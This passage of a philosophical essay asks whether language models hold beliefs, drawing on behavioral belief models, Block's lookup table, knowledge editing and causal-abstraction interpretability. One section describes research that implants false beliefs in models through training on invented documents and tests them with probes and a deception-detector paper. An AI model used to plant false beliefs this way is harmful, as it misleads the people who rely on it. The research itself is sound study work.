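This is a good argument against trusting probes on their own, but it does not show that behavior is enough. Researchers could record a model's activations while varying the stakes, and this internal evidence might help them distinguish belief from acceptance. Watching the fish hunt showed the researchers where to look for the filtering mechanism, but it did not make the mechanism irrelevant.

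### One number behind sixteen answers

If belief is a pattern in behavior, we should be able to infer a model's beliefs from some of its answers and use them to predict others. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this in three domains. In the first, models used clinical and demographic information to judge whether patients had chronic kidney disease. In the second, they read transcripts of Werewolf, a party game in which one player secretly works against the rest, and judged whether a particular player was the werewolf. In the third, they predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

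There were 500 cases in each domain, and each model answered sixteen prompts about every case. One prompt asked for a numerical probability, two offered a choice of five categories, and thirteen asked for a decision, such as whether to vote the player out. Twelve of the decisions came with a rule about when to act, which the researchers framed in three equivalent ways. For example, a bet might win two points if the player is the werewolf and lose one point otherwise. If *p* is the probability that the player is the werewolf, the expected gain is

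2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1

so a model that wants points should take the bet when *p* is more than 1/3. Another prompt gave the threshold of one third directly, and a third said that missing a werewolf was twice as bad as accusing an innocent player.

Smolin and Wilder then represented the model's belief about each case by a single number *z* between 0 and 1. For decision *j*, the chance of a yes depends on *z* as follows:

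logit Pr(yes) = *α<sub>j</sub>* + *β<sub>j</sub>* logit(*z*)

Here logit(*p*) is the logarithm of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), and *α<sub>j</sub>* and *β<sub>j</sub>* are the same for every case. The researchers estimated these constants from some of the cases. For new cases, they inferred *z* from some of the model's answers and used it to predict the rest.

For the most capable models, these predictions ranked the outcomes correctly 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. For the best models, they remained accurate when both the domain and the framing of the decision were new. Adding a second number to represent the belief did not detectably improve the predictions. Weaker models also tended to act only at a higher probability when the prompt described the action as a bet, but this effect largely disappeared in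 the strongest model.

Two of the models reasoned about the same case several times before giving probabilities. About half of the variation in their answers came from the line of reasoning they followed. The pattern may therefore belong partly to a particular conversation rather than to the model as a whole. This fits Chalmers's suggestion that we are talking to something tied to the memory of one conversation.

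These results are good evidence that "belief" is a useful word for predicting capable models. But the formula leaves a tie of the kind Lewis described. Since logit(1 − *z*) is −logit(*z*), we can replace every *z* with 1 − *z*, reverse the sign of every *β<sub>j</sub>*, and get the same predictions about decisions. We can then redescribe a model that is 80 percent sure a player is the werewolf and wants to vote werewolves out as one that is 20 percent sure and wants to vote out innocent players. Smolin and Wilder exclude this interpretation by requiring every *β<sub>j</sub>* to be positive and by assuming that the probabilities a model reports go up with its belief. In a blog post, Wilder argues that we need some standard like this because we can make any behavior look rational by attributing bizarre enough beliefs and preferences. So the behavioral approach also relies on something like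 charity. The formula doesn't determine what the belief is about either. The researchers took its content from their own prompts, and *z* would be the same if the belief were about something else that always went along with being the werewolf.

### Block's lookup table

The best-known objection to this approach is that two systems could behave identically even though only one of them has a mind. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, made the case with an imaginary machine. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour of typing. Each time someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the whole exchange so far and prints the next line, until the hour is up. The machine would respond sensibly to anything, but all of the intelligence in its replies would be the programmers'.

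Block was writing about intelligence, but Williams draws the same conclusion about belief from his creature whose brain looks up its responses in a table. Neither requires a mind to work like ours. Block argues only that some mechanisms are too simple to count. He imagines that we trade with Martians, enjoy their films, and then discover that their minds use very different mechanisms from ours. It would be chauvinistic to decide on that basis that they had never been intelligent.

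In one reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine is unintelligent because of its linguistic behavior, not its internal processing. One way to develop this idea is to ask the machine about this morning's news, which its programmers could not have known when they wrote the list. Block could respond by adding conversations for every possible morning, but the machine would still have no way to tell which conversations fit the actual morning.

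Another reply is that nobody could build the machine. If a conversation is 1,000 words long and each word has only two sensible choices, there are 2<sup>1000</sup> possible conversations, or about 10<sup>301</sup>. The observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Any real system that can talk sensibly for an hour must therefore do something cleverer than look up its answers. This makes behavior excellent evidence of intelligence in practice, but it does not make the two the same thing. If anything, it suggests that we trust behavior because it is evidence of the processing behind it.

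An interpretationist could also accept that the machine has beliefs. The three criteria that Lederman and Mahowald use may make this hard to avoid. ELIZA fails because its rules are so simple that we can use them to predict what it will say. Block's table is far too large for anyone to use this way, so the hypothesis that the machine has beliefs would be the more useful explanation. Readers who find it incredible that a lookup table could acquire beliefs by getting bigger have a good reason to think that internals matter.

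Even so, we cannot use Block's argument to choose between two contents. We could use it to deny that a lookup table believes anything, but not to decide whether a more sophisticated system has beliefs about Paris or about what people say.

### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

Researchers can also change a network's internals to give it a new belief and see whether its behavior changes to match. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues did this with a language model called GPT-J. As Chalmers describes it, they first located a fact using a method called *causal tracing*. They gave the model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completed with "Paris". Then they corrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer produced "Paris". Finally, they repeated the corrupted run while restoring the original activations in one place at a time. Apart from the last step before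 the output, restoring certain activations in a middle layer did the most to bring back "Paris", which suggests that the fact depends on that layer.

The next step was to edit the layer. Part of it multiplies incoming vectors by a matrix of weights *W*. If *k* is the vector that arrives when the prompt mentions the Eiffel Tower, the layer sends on *Wk*, which helps to produce "Paris". Let *v* be a vector that would produce "Rome" instead. Meng's method replaces *W* with

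*W′* = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)*u*ᵀ

where *u* is a vector chosen so that *u*ᵀ*k* = 1. The layer now responds to *k* with *Wk* + (*v* − *Wk*), which is just *v*. Its response to any vector *x* for which *u*ᵀ*x* = 0 stays the same.

The edited model outputs that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, and that people who want to see the tower should fly there. But if the prompt is "Rome has a tower called", it does not output "the Eiffel Tower". Edits also seem sensitive to the particular words in a prompt. The model handles "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately, even though they mean the same thing. The two obvious descriptions of the edited model agree about the first prompt below, but not the other two.

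| Prompt | If it believes the tower is in Rome | If it only completes one sentence with "Rome" | What the edited model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Eiffel Tower is in" | "Rome" | "Rome" | "Rome" |
| A request for advice on seeing the tower | Go to Rome | Go to Paris | Go to Rome |
| "Rome has a tower called" | "the Eiffel Tower" | Something else | Something else |

Neither description fits all three rows. The model has learned more than how to complete a sentence, but less than someone who believes the tower is in Rome. A more accurate description is that it often writes as though the tower were in Rome when the prompt mentions the tower.

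Later methods have not solved the problem. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) reports most researchers in the field agree that edits generalize extremely poorly, but it questions whether this is inevitable or a result of how people have approached editing. According to *CRANE* (2026), in models that reason step by step about images and text, edits that change the weights deeply enough to generalize also destroy the format of the model's reasoning, while gentler methods don't generalize.

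### How deeply models believe implanted facts

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared three ways of implanting a false claim, for example that cakes bake best at 450 degrees Fahrenheit instead of 350. The first was to tell the model the claim in a persuasive prompt. The second was AlphaEdit, which edits weights directly, as Meng's earlier method does. The third was to train the model on 40,000 invented documents, including news articles and textbooks, that treated the claim as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They implanted 24 claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. Some were plausible, such as a false report about recent politics, and others were absurd, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

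The researchers first tested how far each claim spread. They asked the models to write code for a smart oven, or to estimate how much bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how hot their ovens get. Models that had read the prompt or trained on the documents usually applied the false claim, but directly edited models usually did not.

They then pressured the models by telling them that their training had included something false and asking them to answer according to what they actually believed. They also had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. The prompted models often abandoned the claim, while the models trained on documents mostly defended it unless it was absurd, and sometimes tried to convince their opponent. More time to think made little difference to Qwen3-32B, another model the researchers had trained in the same way.

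Tests of the model trained to believe in inverse cube gravity gave conflicting results. The model used that law to solve physics problems, but when the researchers asked it to find the mistakes in a text that stated the law, it correctly said that the law was false. An interpreter could say that the model believes the law only in some contexts, or that it never believed the law and was role-playing when it solved the problems. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that researchers who train a model on invented documents need the same methods to check whether the training worked as they would use to check any other belief, and that they face the same worries about role-playing and changes of context.

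Slocum and colleagues also trained probes on the models' internals to distinguish true from false statements of general knowledge, then applied them to the implanted claims. After either prompting or training on documents, the probes mostly classified the false claim as true and the real fact as false, unless the claim was absurd. For the prompted models, this result conflicts with how easily they gave up the claim under pressure. Slocum and colleagues took this collapse to show that the underlying belief had not changed, so in this case they trusted the wider behavior over the probes.

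A stricter test produced the opposite conflict. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model and trained new probes to pick out the false claims, testing them each time on a topic they had not seen. The probes identified most of the false claims, including some of a kind that models defend under pressure, and missed only the most plausible ones. But the researchers warn that a detectable difference need not mean that the model disbelieves the false claims. For example, the invented documents contained unusually many words that express surprise, and the probes may have picked up on those words.

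### Wider behavior and the Eiffel Tower

The two descriptions in the Eiffel Tower case therefore agreed only because the first test used so few prompts. Anyone could have separated them by asking for travel advice or reversing the sentence, without knowing anything about the middle layers.

The model's internals did help explain the result. In Meng's formula, the edit has its full effect when the layer receives the vector *k*, which comes from a mention of the Eiffel Tower. The prompt "Rome has a tower called" does not mention it. If the vectors the layer receives instead have little in common with *u*, the layer will respond almost as it did before the edit. Someone who understood the formula could therefore have predicted that the reversed prompt would be a good test. But the evidence against the belief was still the model's answer to that prompt.

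A stronger case for looking at internals comes from *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026), which reports that editing does not erase the original facts. The researchers used a small set of edits to train a mask that switches off selected parts of the network. With the mask in place, edited models could again produce original facts that had not been used to train the mask. A behaviorist can reply that the experiment shows what a different network would output, one with some parts switched off, and not that the edited models had known the original facts all along.

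A model trained on a false claim sometimes states the original fact without any intervention. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) describes a version of Qwen3 that researchers trained to say that the official language of Japan is Swedish. When it reasoned step by step, it first recalled this claim and then corrected itself, because "in reality" the language is Japanese. Anyone who read that answer would doubt that the model believed the implanted claim, whatever its activations looked like. If two attributions predicted the same reasoning and the same answer for every possible prompt, no transcript could help us choose between them, and Dennett would say that there was nothing left to find out.

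## Whether the tie returns inside the network

To break a tie by looking inside a network, researchers usually try to find out which algorithm it runs, as they seem to have done for addition. To do this, they have to translate the network's activations into the steps of an algorithm, and a rival interpreter may be able to translate the same activations into the steps of a different one. If every translation is acceptable, looking inside only replaces the tie between belief attributions with a tie between algorithms.

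### Rocks, walls and word processors

Philosophers first discussed this problem for ordinary physical objects. Shagrir, in *computation implementation cognition*, explains that Putnam offered a proof in 1988 that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite automaton, an abstract machine that moves between a limited number of states according to fixed rules. In 1992 John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him implemented WordStar, a word processor.

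Suppose an automaton alternates between two states, A and B. A rock warming in the sun passes through four slightly different physical states in four minutes. If we let "A" stand for the first or third of these states and "B" for the second or fourth, the rock goes from A to B, back to A and on to B, just as the automaton does. We could match the same four states to four steps of any other automaton.

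A forum post, *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, points out that a list of consecutive integers would do as well as the rock, because we can pair each integer with one step of any computation. The pairing only lists the steps, so somebody has to work them out first.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that Putnam's argument fails but shows that we need a better account of implementation. On Chalmers's account, an object implements a computation only if it would also have gone through the right states in other circumstances. Putnam's rock matches only a single run of the automaton. If the automaton also has a rule for moving from C to D, something about the rock has to ensure that it would make that move if it were ever in C. The object must also have separate parts that correspond to the parts of the computation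 and affect each other in the same way. Nothing in Searle's wall would have changed in the right way if someone had typed a different letter.

In *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop 2002), Mark Bishop rejected this appeal to what would have happened. He argued that over a limited period every open system goes through the same sequence of states as an automaton running a program, which is a weaker claim than Putnam's. His argument may trouble people who think that running a program is enough for conscious experience, since it would be odd if an experience depended on things that never happen. It matters less for belief, because when we say that Mary wants mushroom soup, we are partly talking about what she would do if the restaurant ran out.

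Under Chalmers's conditions, we still have to decide which parts of an object to count and how to match them to the computation. Godfrey-Smith's *Online Papers* describes a 2009 article in which he extends arguments by Putnam, Searle and others. These arguments suggest that a functional description of a mind either applies trivially to any complex system or only describes behavior. Neither kind of description would help an interpreter choose between two attributions that already fit all the behavior.

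### Swapping part of one run into another

With a neural network, researchers can test Chalmers's conditions by experiment. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, did this for a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The input is two pairs of objects. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does, and "no" otherwise. In symbols, the question is whether

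(*x*<sub>1</sub> = *x*<sub>2</sub>) = (*x*<sub>3</sub> = *x*<sub>4</sub>)

A natural algorithm checks whether the left pair is equal, then whether the right pair is equal, and then whether these two results agree. A network could give all the right answers without working this way. To test whether a network uses this algorithm, researchers run it on a *base* input such as A A B C, where the answer is "no" because only the left pair is equal. They also run it on a *source* input whose left pair is unequal, such as D E F F, where the answer is also "no".

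They then insert the source's value for the left pair into the base run. In the algorithm, both pairs now count as unequal, so the answer changes to "yes". If the network uses this algorithm, inserting the corresponding activations should change its answer to "yes" too. The network cannot pass this test by copying the source's answer, because the answer to both inputs was "no".

Researchers call this an *interchange intervention*. An algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of a network if the two always match under corresponding interventions. That is, intervening on the network and then translating its states into the algorithm's variables gives the same result as translating the intervention first and then running the algorithm with it.

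The hard part is finding the activations that correspond to the left pair. They may not belong to any particular neurons, as Geiger, Wu and colleagues show with a tiny network that computes "and". Its inputs *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> are 1 for true and 0 for false, and it has two neurons:

*h*<sub>1</sub> = 0.94*x*<sub>1</sub> − 0.34*x*<sub>2</sub>

*h*<sub>2</sub> = 0.34*x*<sub>1</sub> + 0.94*x*<sub>2</sub>

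The network outputs "true" if *h*<sub>1</sub> + *h*<sub>2</sub> is more than 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1. Suppose the base input is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). If we insert the source's first value into the base, both values are true, so the algorithm outputs "true". But if we copy *h*<sub>1</sub> from the source, the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network still outputs "false" and seems to fail the test.

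However, the two formulas rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so the information about the first input is spread across both neurons. If we rotate the activations back, the first coordinate is *x*<sub>1</sub> and the second is *x*<sub>2</sub>. We can then copy the first coordinate from the source and rotate the result forward again. The sum is now 1.88, and the network outputs "true".

Geiger, Wu and colleagues developed a method called *distributed alignment search* that finds such rotations automatically:

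1. Choose a layer, and decide how many coordinates to reserve for each variable in the algorithm.
2. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and record the activations *h*<sub>b</sub> and *h*<sub>s</sub>.
3. Rotate both with a matrix *R*, copy the coordinates for the chosen variable from *Rh*<sub>s</sub> into *Rh*<sub>b</sub>, and rotate the result back with *R*<sup>−1</sup>.
4. Let the network finish its run, and compare its answer with the algorithm's.
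5. Adjust *R* to make the answers agree more often, and repeat with other inputs. The network's weights stay the same throughout.

The *alignment map* is the function that translates activations into the algorithm's variables. Here it consists of a rotation and a choice of coordinates. *Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of test interventions after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. Since the equality task has two possible answers, guessing would score about 50 percent.

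In the first layer of a network with 16 neurons per layer, the search found a rotation with an IIA of 100 percent for the algorithm that checks both pairs. Without a rotation, groups of whole neurons reached at most 73 percent. The researchers also tried an algorithm that gives the same answers but stores the first object and does everything else in a single step. Its IIA was between 49 and 55 percent. The two algorithms therefore tie on behavior but differ in how well they match the network's internals, which is the kind of result people hope for when they look inside a network for a tie-breaker.

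Another experiment shows why even a perfect score needs careful interpretation. Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained BERT, an older language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another when they differ by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". They found a state that seemed to represent whether the first word entails the second, with an IIA of 100 percent. But a second rotation could split this state into one part for each word, with an IIA of up to 98 percent, so the state apparently recorded the two words rather than the relation between them. The same method reached an IIA of only about 51 percent when they used it to look for the first object in the equality network's state for the left pair.

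They also tested the method on untrained networks, which had random weights and answered no better than chance. No rotation helped in small networks, but the IIA rose as they made the layers much larger than the input. The search could make a large enough random network behave somewhat as though it were running an algorithm it had never learned.

### A map for every algorithm

Rotations are linear maps, in which each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old ones. The definition of causal abstraction does not require the alignment map to be linear. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be any reversible function that works layer by layer, then, under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task. The theorem covers interventions that insert values from other runs,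 as interchange interventions do.

| Assumption | How plausible it is |
|---|---|
| We could list all the possible inputs, even if the list never ended. | This is true of texts, because each one is a finite string of tokens. |
| No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer. | Sutter and colleagues proved that this almost always holds for transformers, the usual design for language models, before training. |
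| At every layer, some activations would make the network give each possible answer. | It can fail in theory when there are many possible answers, but rarely seems to in practice. |
| The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer. | It should hold for most reasonable algorithms, because current networks are so large. |
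| The network solves the task. | If it did not, its answers would differ from those of an algorithm that does. |

Constructing a map for the equality task shows how the proof works. Suppose the algorithm has one intermediate variable, whether the left pair is equal. We give every input its own code number, so that A A B C might be 17 and D E F F might be 42. Since no two inputs produce the same activations, we can work out the code from the activations. We are free to choose the map, so we choose one that translates the activations for the first input into the coordinates (17, 17) and those for the second into (42, 42). The first coordinate is for the left pair, and the other is spare.

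An interchange intervention copies the first coordinate from the source to the base, which gives (42, 17). No input has these coordinates, so we have not yet assigned any activations to them. Under the algorithm, the left pair (from input 42) and the right pair (from input 17) are both unequal, so the answer is "yes". We then choose activations that would make the network answer "yes" and let (42, 17) stand for them.

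We do the same for every other combination, each time choosing activations that we have not already used. We never run out, because if some activations make the network answer "yes", so do all the activations close enough to them, and there are more of these than any list of inputs could use up. The full proof repeats this layer by layer. In each layer, the spare coordinate preserves the information about everything earlier, so the algorithm's other variables are always available.

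The result resembles Block's lookup table. With 1,000 inputs, a million combinations of coordinates are possible, but the network produces only 1,000 of them in its ordinary runs. We fill in the other 999,000 ourselves, using the algorithm. The network only has to tell its inputs apart and be able to answer both "yes" and "no". As with the list of integers, somebody has already done the computation to write down the map.

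The proof treats activations as numbers with unlimited precision, but the limited precision of real computers is only a weak objection to it. A 16-bit coordinate can hold only 65,536 different values, far too few to give every text its own code, but a map could use hundreds of coordinates for a variable instead of one.

If we accept all such maps, whether a network implements an algorithm depends only on its answers, as long as the other four assumptions hold. This is the second half of Godfrey-Smith's dilemma, in which a functional description describes only behavior. Clock networks and pizza networks would each implement both the clock and pizza algorithms, so their internals would give a computational interpreter no reason to tell them apart.

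The theorem also makes it hard to say where a network represents something. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that agreement under interventions does not by itself show where a network represents each of the algorithm's variables. Researchers usually address this by assigning each variable its own group of coordinates. But in the map we just constructed, the code in the first coordinate identifies the whole input. It contains as much information about the right pair as about the left, so calling it the coordinate for the left pair was arbitrary. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that even when researchers have settled on an algorithm, there may be more than one map between it and the network.

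### What powerful maps find in practice

Because a map can exist without anyone being able to find it, Sutter and colleagues trained maps of different kinds and measured their IIA on inputs not used in training. The simplest maps selected whole neurons, and the next simplest were linear. The most powerful were reversible neural networks, whose inputs can always be recovered from their outputs.

They began with a small network for the equality task. With linear maps, their results mostly matched those of Geiger, Wu and colleagues. The variables for the two pairs were easy to find in the first layer and hard to find in the third. With nonlinear maps, the IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so the earlier result about where the network represents the variables depended on the choice of map.

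They also applied a nonlinear map to the network before training, when its weights were random, and the IIA was still over 80 percent. As training went on, simpler maps gradually reached higher scores. An untrained network has not learned to compare pairs of objects, so the map must have supplied much of the algorithm.

The results for language models were more extreme. Sutter and colleagues tested four sizes of Pythia model on sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the correct next word is "Juana". Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet the researchers found perfect alignments for all four sizes before training, when none of the models could do it. They could also align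 the algorithm with the two smaller models after training, although less accurately. They suspect that long training had made these models' activations too similar for the map to use easily.

These experiments go further than the theorem, which applies only to networks that solve the task, because they find high IIA even in networks that cannot solve it. Nobody would explain the behavior of a network like that by saying it runs an algorithm for the task. So a high IIA from a powerful map is not, on its own, evidence that a network runs the algorithm.

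Another experiment is especially useful because the researchers knew the right answer in advance. Let P, Q and R be three statements about which objects are equal. There are two ways to calculate the same result:

(P and Q) or (Q and R)

Q and (P or R)

The two methods are logically equivalent, so a network that uses one gives the same output on every input as a network that uses the other. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to use the first method and another to use the second. With linear maps, they could identify the right method in both networks. In the first network's second layer, the IIA was about 100 percent for the right method and 75 percent for the other. In the second network, the figures were about 100 percent and 65 percent. But with nonlinear maps, both methods scored almost perfectly in both networks, so the internal evidence no longer broke the tie.

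In the equality task, the algorithm that stores the first object stayed close to 50 percent with every kind of map, even the powerful ones. The network had not lost the information, since 1,280,000 different inputs all produced different activations. The maps seem to have failed because the network pushes inputs together if their pairs are equal or unequal in the same way. In the third layer, the closest two such inputs were only about 0.0003 apart, while the closest two that differed in this respect were about 0.015 apart. To recover the first object, a map must separate points that are very close together. With only 1,000 training examples, the map scored over 99 percent on those examples, but it lacked the capacity to fit the full training set.

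In the main experiments, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested with completely different names, they could no longer find an alignment for the untrained model with 410 million parameters. In the main text, they describe this as a general failure of the map on new names, but their appendix shows that it happened only with the untrained model. For the trained model, the nonlinear map still had an IIA of 100 percent, and a linear map did reasonably well.

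### Predicting what a network will do next

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem's conclusion. They think a minimal notion of implementation is useful, even if a network then implements every algorithm that some map can align with it. On a common view, a causal explanation says how something would change if other things were different, and even the strangest of these maps provides that. Anyone who had the map could use it to control the network's answers exactly as the algorithm predicts. But Geiger, Harding and Icard deny that every such map gives a good explanation of what the network does.

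They illustrate this with an unusual circuit for the equality task. One part computes whether the left pair is equal. Another computes the final answer directly from all four objects and sends it to the output. No part computes whether the right pair is equal, and the part for the left pair has no effect on the answer. Yet a reversible map turns this circuit into the ordinary algorithm, because we can work out whether the right pair is equal from the final answer and whether the left pair is equal.

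The difficulty appears when we intervene. Changing the part for the left pair is not enough to insert "unequal" there, because the output does not depend on that part. We also have to rewire the part that computes the answer, so that it outputs "yes" exactly when the right pair is unequal. Many people would say that this circuit does not really use the ordinary algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard think that such intuitions are about good explanation. We usually want to explain more than a fixed list of answers from one network at one time. We want to know what the network will do with inputs we have not tried, or after it has learned something new, and some maps are much better than others for those purposes.

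Suppose a child can do the equality task with shapes and faces, and we think she compares the relations within the two pairs. If she can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we would expect her to do the task with arrows too. If she fails, we were probably wrong about what she had learned. Geiger, Harding and Icard want to test alignment maps in the same way. They cite Huang and colleagues, who found that locating an algorithm's variables inside a model helped predict how it would handle new versions of a task. For example, a model that can judge whether a price lies between two others might be given the same question in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira.

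This demand is reasonable, and the experiment with new names gives it some support. A map for the trained Pythia model still worked when the names changed, but the map for the untrained model did not. Geiger, Harding and Icard also say that Sutter and colleagues found the necessary interventions strikingly hard to learn, even with multi-layered reversible networks. That is true only of the algorithm that stores the first object. The reversible networks learned nearly perfect maps for the other two equality algorithms, and also for untrained language models. So we cannot rely on gerrymandered maps being too hard to find.

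Testing a map on inputs that resemble its training data is also not enough, because the nonlinear maps for P, Q and R passed that test with both methods. The new inputs have to be different enough that a map which merely fits the training data would fail. Even this test cannot rule out the theorem's own map, because we construct it for every possible input at once, which leaves no new input on which it could fail. We can still object that we needed the algorithm to construct this map, so we learn nothing from it about the network's answers that we couldn't learn from the algorithm alone.

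Predictions about learning may be more useful here. Suppose we retrain either of the two logical networks to use a looser standard for Q, using only examples where P is true and R is false. A network that uses "Q and (P or R)" computes Q once, so the new standard should carry over to cases where R is true and P is false. A network that uses "(P and Q) or (Q and R)" might change only how it computes "P and Q". The two networks give the same answer to every input before this training but could give different answers afterwards. This applies Davies's revision test to algorithms instead of theories of meaning, and it has the same weakness, because a revision might spread for other reasons.

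Geiger, Harding and Icard add that good explanations depend on the goals of the people who want them, and that the right restrictions on maps may differ between brains and artificial networks, and from task to task. This is fine for explanations, but it would be odd if what a network believed depended on what its researchers wanted to predict. An interpretationist could avoid this by treating successful prediction as *evidence* that a map describes states the network uses, but then something other than our interests has to make one map correct.

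Some researchers have looked for restrictions that do not depend on prediction. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) describes three remedies for gerrymandered maps. The first is to require that each variable in the algorithm correspond to its own group of variables in the system. If the system's variables are neurons, this excludes the theorem's map, but it also excludes the rotation that Geiger, Wu and colleagues needed. The second is to intervene on several variables at once. This can catch maps that get only single changes right, but the theorem already covers such combinations. The third is to penalize maps that ignore some causal influences. According to the paper, these remedies reduce the problem but do not eliminate it.

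### How far the comparison with Lewis goes

The theorem resembles Lewis's exchange of probabilities and desirabilities between two worlds, which leaves Karl's choices unchanged. In the theorem, many different activations make the network give the same answer, and a combination of coordinates can stand for any of them. In both cases, the result fits perfectly because the test doesn't measure what we rearranged.

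The proposed solutions are similar too. Geiger, Harding and Icard, citing Godfrey-Smith, mention that we might restrict alignment maps to natural ones, as Lewis did for contents. They point out that this restriction would need support beyond the view that explanation is about control, since unnatural maps also give us control. Linear maps are an obvious candidate for the natural ones, but that needs its own argument.

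Lewis's trade-off between naturalness and fit also has a counterpart in the trade-off between a map's simplicity and its accuracy. Sutter and colleagues conclude that we have no principled way to weigh the two once we allow nonlinear maps. Lewis's trade-off was vague too, but this didn't matter when two attributions fitted equally well, and the same is true for P, Q and R. Both methods reach almost 100 percent accuracy with a complex map, but only one also does so with a simple map. Even a slight preference for simplicity would favor that method, and in both networks it was the one the researchers had trained the network to use.

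But the analogy fails in an important respect, because the theorem varies the map from the vehicle to the algorithm's variables and holds their meanings fixed. The variable always concerns whether the left pair is equal, and the question is which activations carry it. Lewis's exchange varies the content instead, and leaves the vehicle and its causes and effects unchanged.

A restriction on maps could therefore settle which activations carry a variable and still leave open what the variable means. Suppose everyone agrees that the rotation with an IIA of 100 percent is the right map for the equality network. An interpreter could still say that, for both pairs, the state we read as "equal" means "unequal" and vice versa. On this reading, the network is always wrong about each pair, but its final answer is always right, because two results agree exactly when their opposites agree. Every interchange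 intervention has the same effect, so the IIA is still 100 percent.

Charity easily excludes this interpretation, since under it the network makes two mistakes on every input. It is less clear what would exclude a rival under which the network makes no mistakes. If researchers found a simple map from activations to a variable that was "yes" for true statements and "no" for false ones, and that variable predicted everything the model went on to do, they would know which activations to change, but they would still have to show that the variable was about whether Paris is the capital of France and not about whether people say so.

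## Whether linearity is a principled restriction

Researchers who look for an algorithm's variables inside a network usually allow only linear alignment maps. This excludes the maps that can align any algorithm with any network, but many other restrictions would too, so we need a reason to choose linearity in particular. Researchers usually cite the *linear representation hypothesis*, a claim about how networks store information.

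### What the hypothesis says

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the current use of the term to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, who wrote that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. A feature can be any property of the input, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural. The strong version of the hypothesis covers every feature a network uses, so one counterexample refutes it. Defenders of the weak version, which covers only some features, can dismiss any counterexample as a feature the hypothesis doesn't cover.

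Lee and colleagues propose making the hypothesis testable by stating it for one feature at a time, in a given layer of a given model and for a given set of inputs. The inputs matter because a linear method can succeed on one set and fail on another. GloVe, an early system that turned words into vectors, solved 75 percent of the problems on one analogy test ("man is to woman as king is to what?") by adding and subtracting vectors, but fewer than 30 percent on a larger test.

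Let *h(x)* be the activation vector for input *x*, and let *y(x)* be 1 if the input has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. We can *read* the feature linearly if there are fixed weights *w* and a fixed number *b* such that

*w · h(x)* + *b* ≈ *y(x)*

with an average error below some tolerance chosen in advance. Researchers often also claim that they can *change* the feature linearly, by adding the same vector *v* to the activations whatever the input. A definition by Park and colleagues, which *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) adopts, requires that adding *v* leave the probabilities of other attributes alone. It is a further claim that the network itself *uses* the linear information. If it does, altering that information should alter the output as a real change in the feature would.

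A vector that is good for reading a feature may be a poor choice for changing it. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that the two kinds of vector change differently when we rescale the activations. Suppose *w*, which reads the feature, and *v*, which changes it, are both (1, 1). If we multiply the first activation by 10 and divide the weights that read it by 10, the network's outputs stay the same. But to have the same effects as before, *w* must now be (0.1, 1) and *v* must be (10, 1), which puts them about 79 degrees apart.

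Attention heads allow this kind of rescaling in the vectors they use to compare tokens, so we can't learn anything about what the model computes from the angles between those vectors. But any such rescaling keeps lines straight and planes flat, so it still makes sense to ask whether a feature lies in a flat subspace.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

The network that learned Othello from lists of moves became the best-known test of the hypothesis. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change color. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained the network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. In new games, its top choice of move was illegal 0.01 percent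 of the time, compared with 93.29 percent before training. When they excluded all games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves from training, the error rate was still 0.02 percent, so the network had not simply memorized games.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to say whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20.4 percent of the time, not much better than their 26.7 percent error on an untrained network. Non-linear probes reduced the error to 1.7 percent. Li and colleagues concluded that the representation of the board appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

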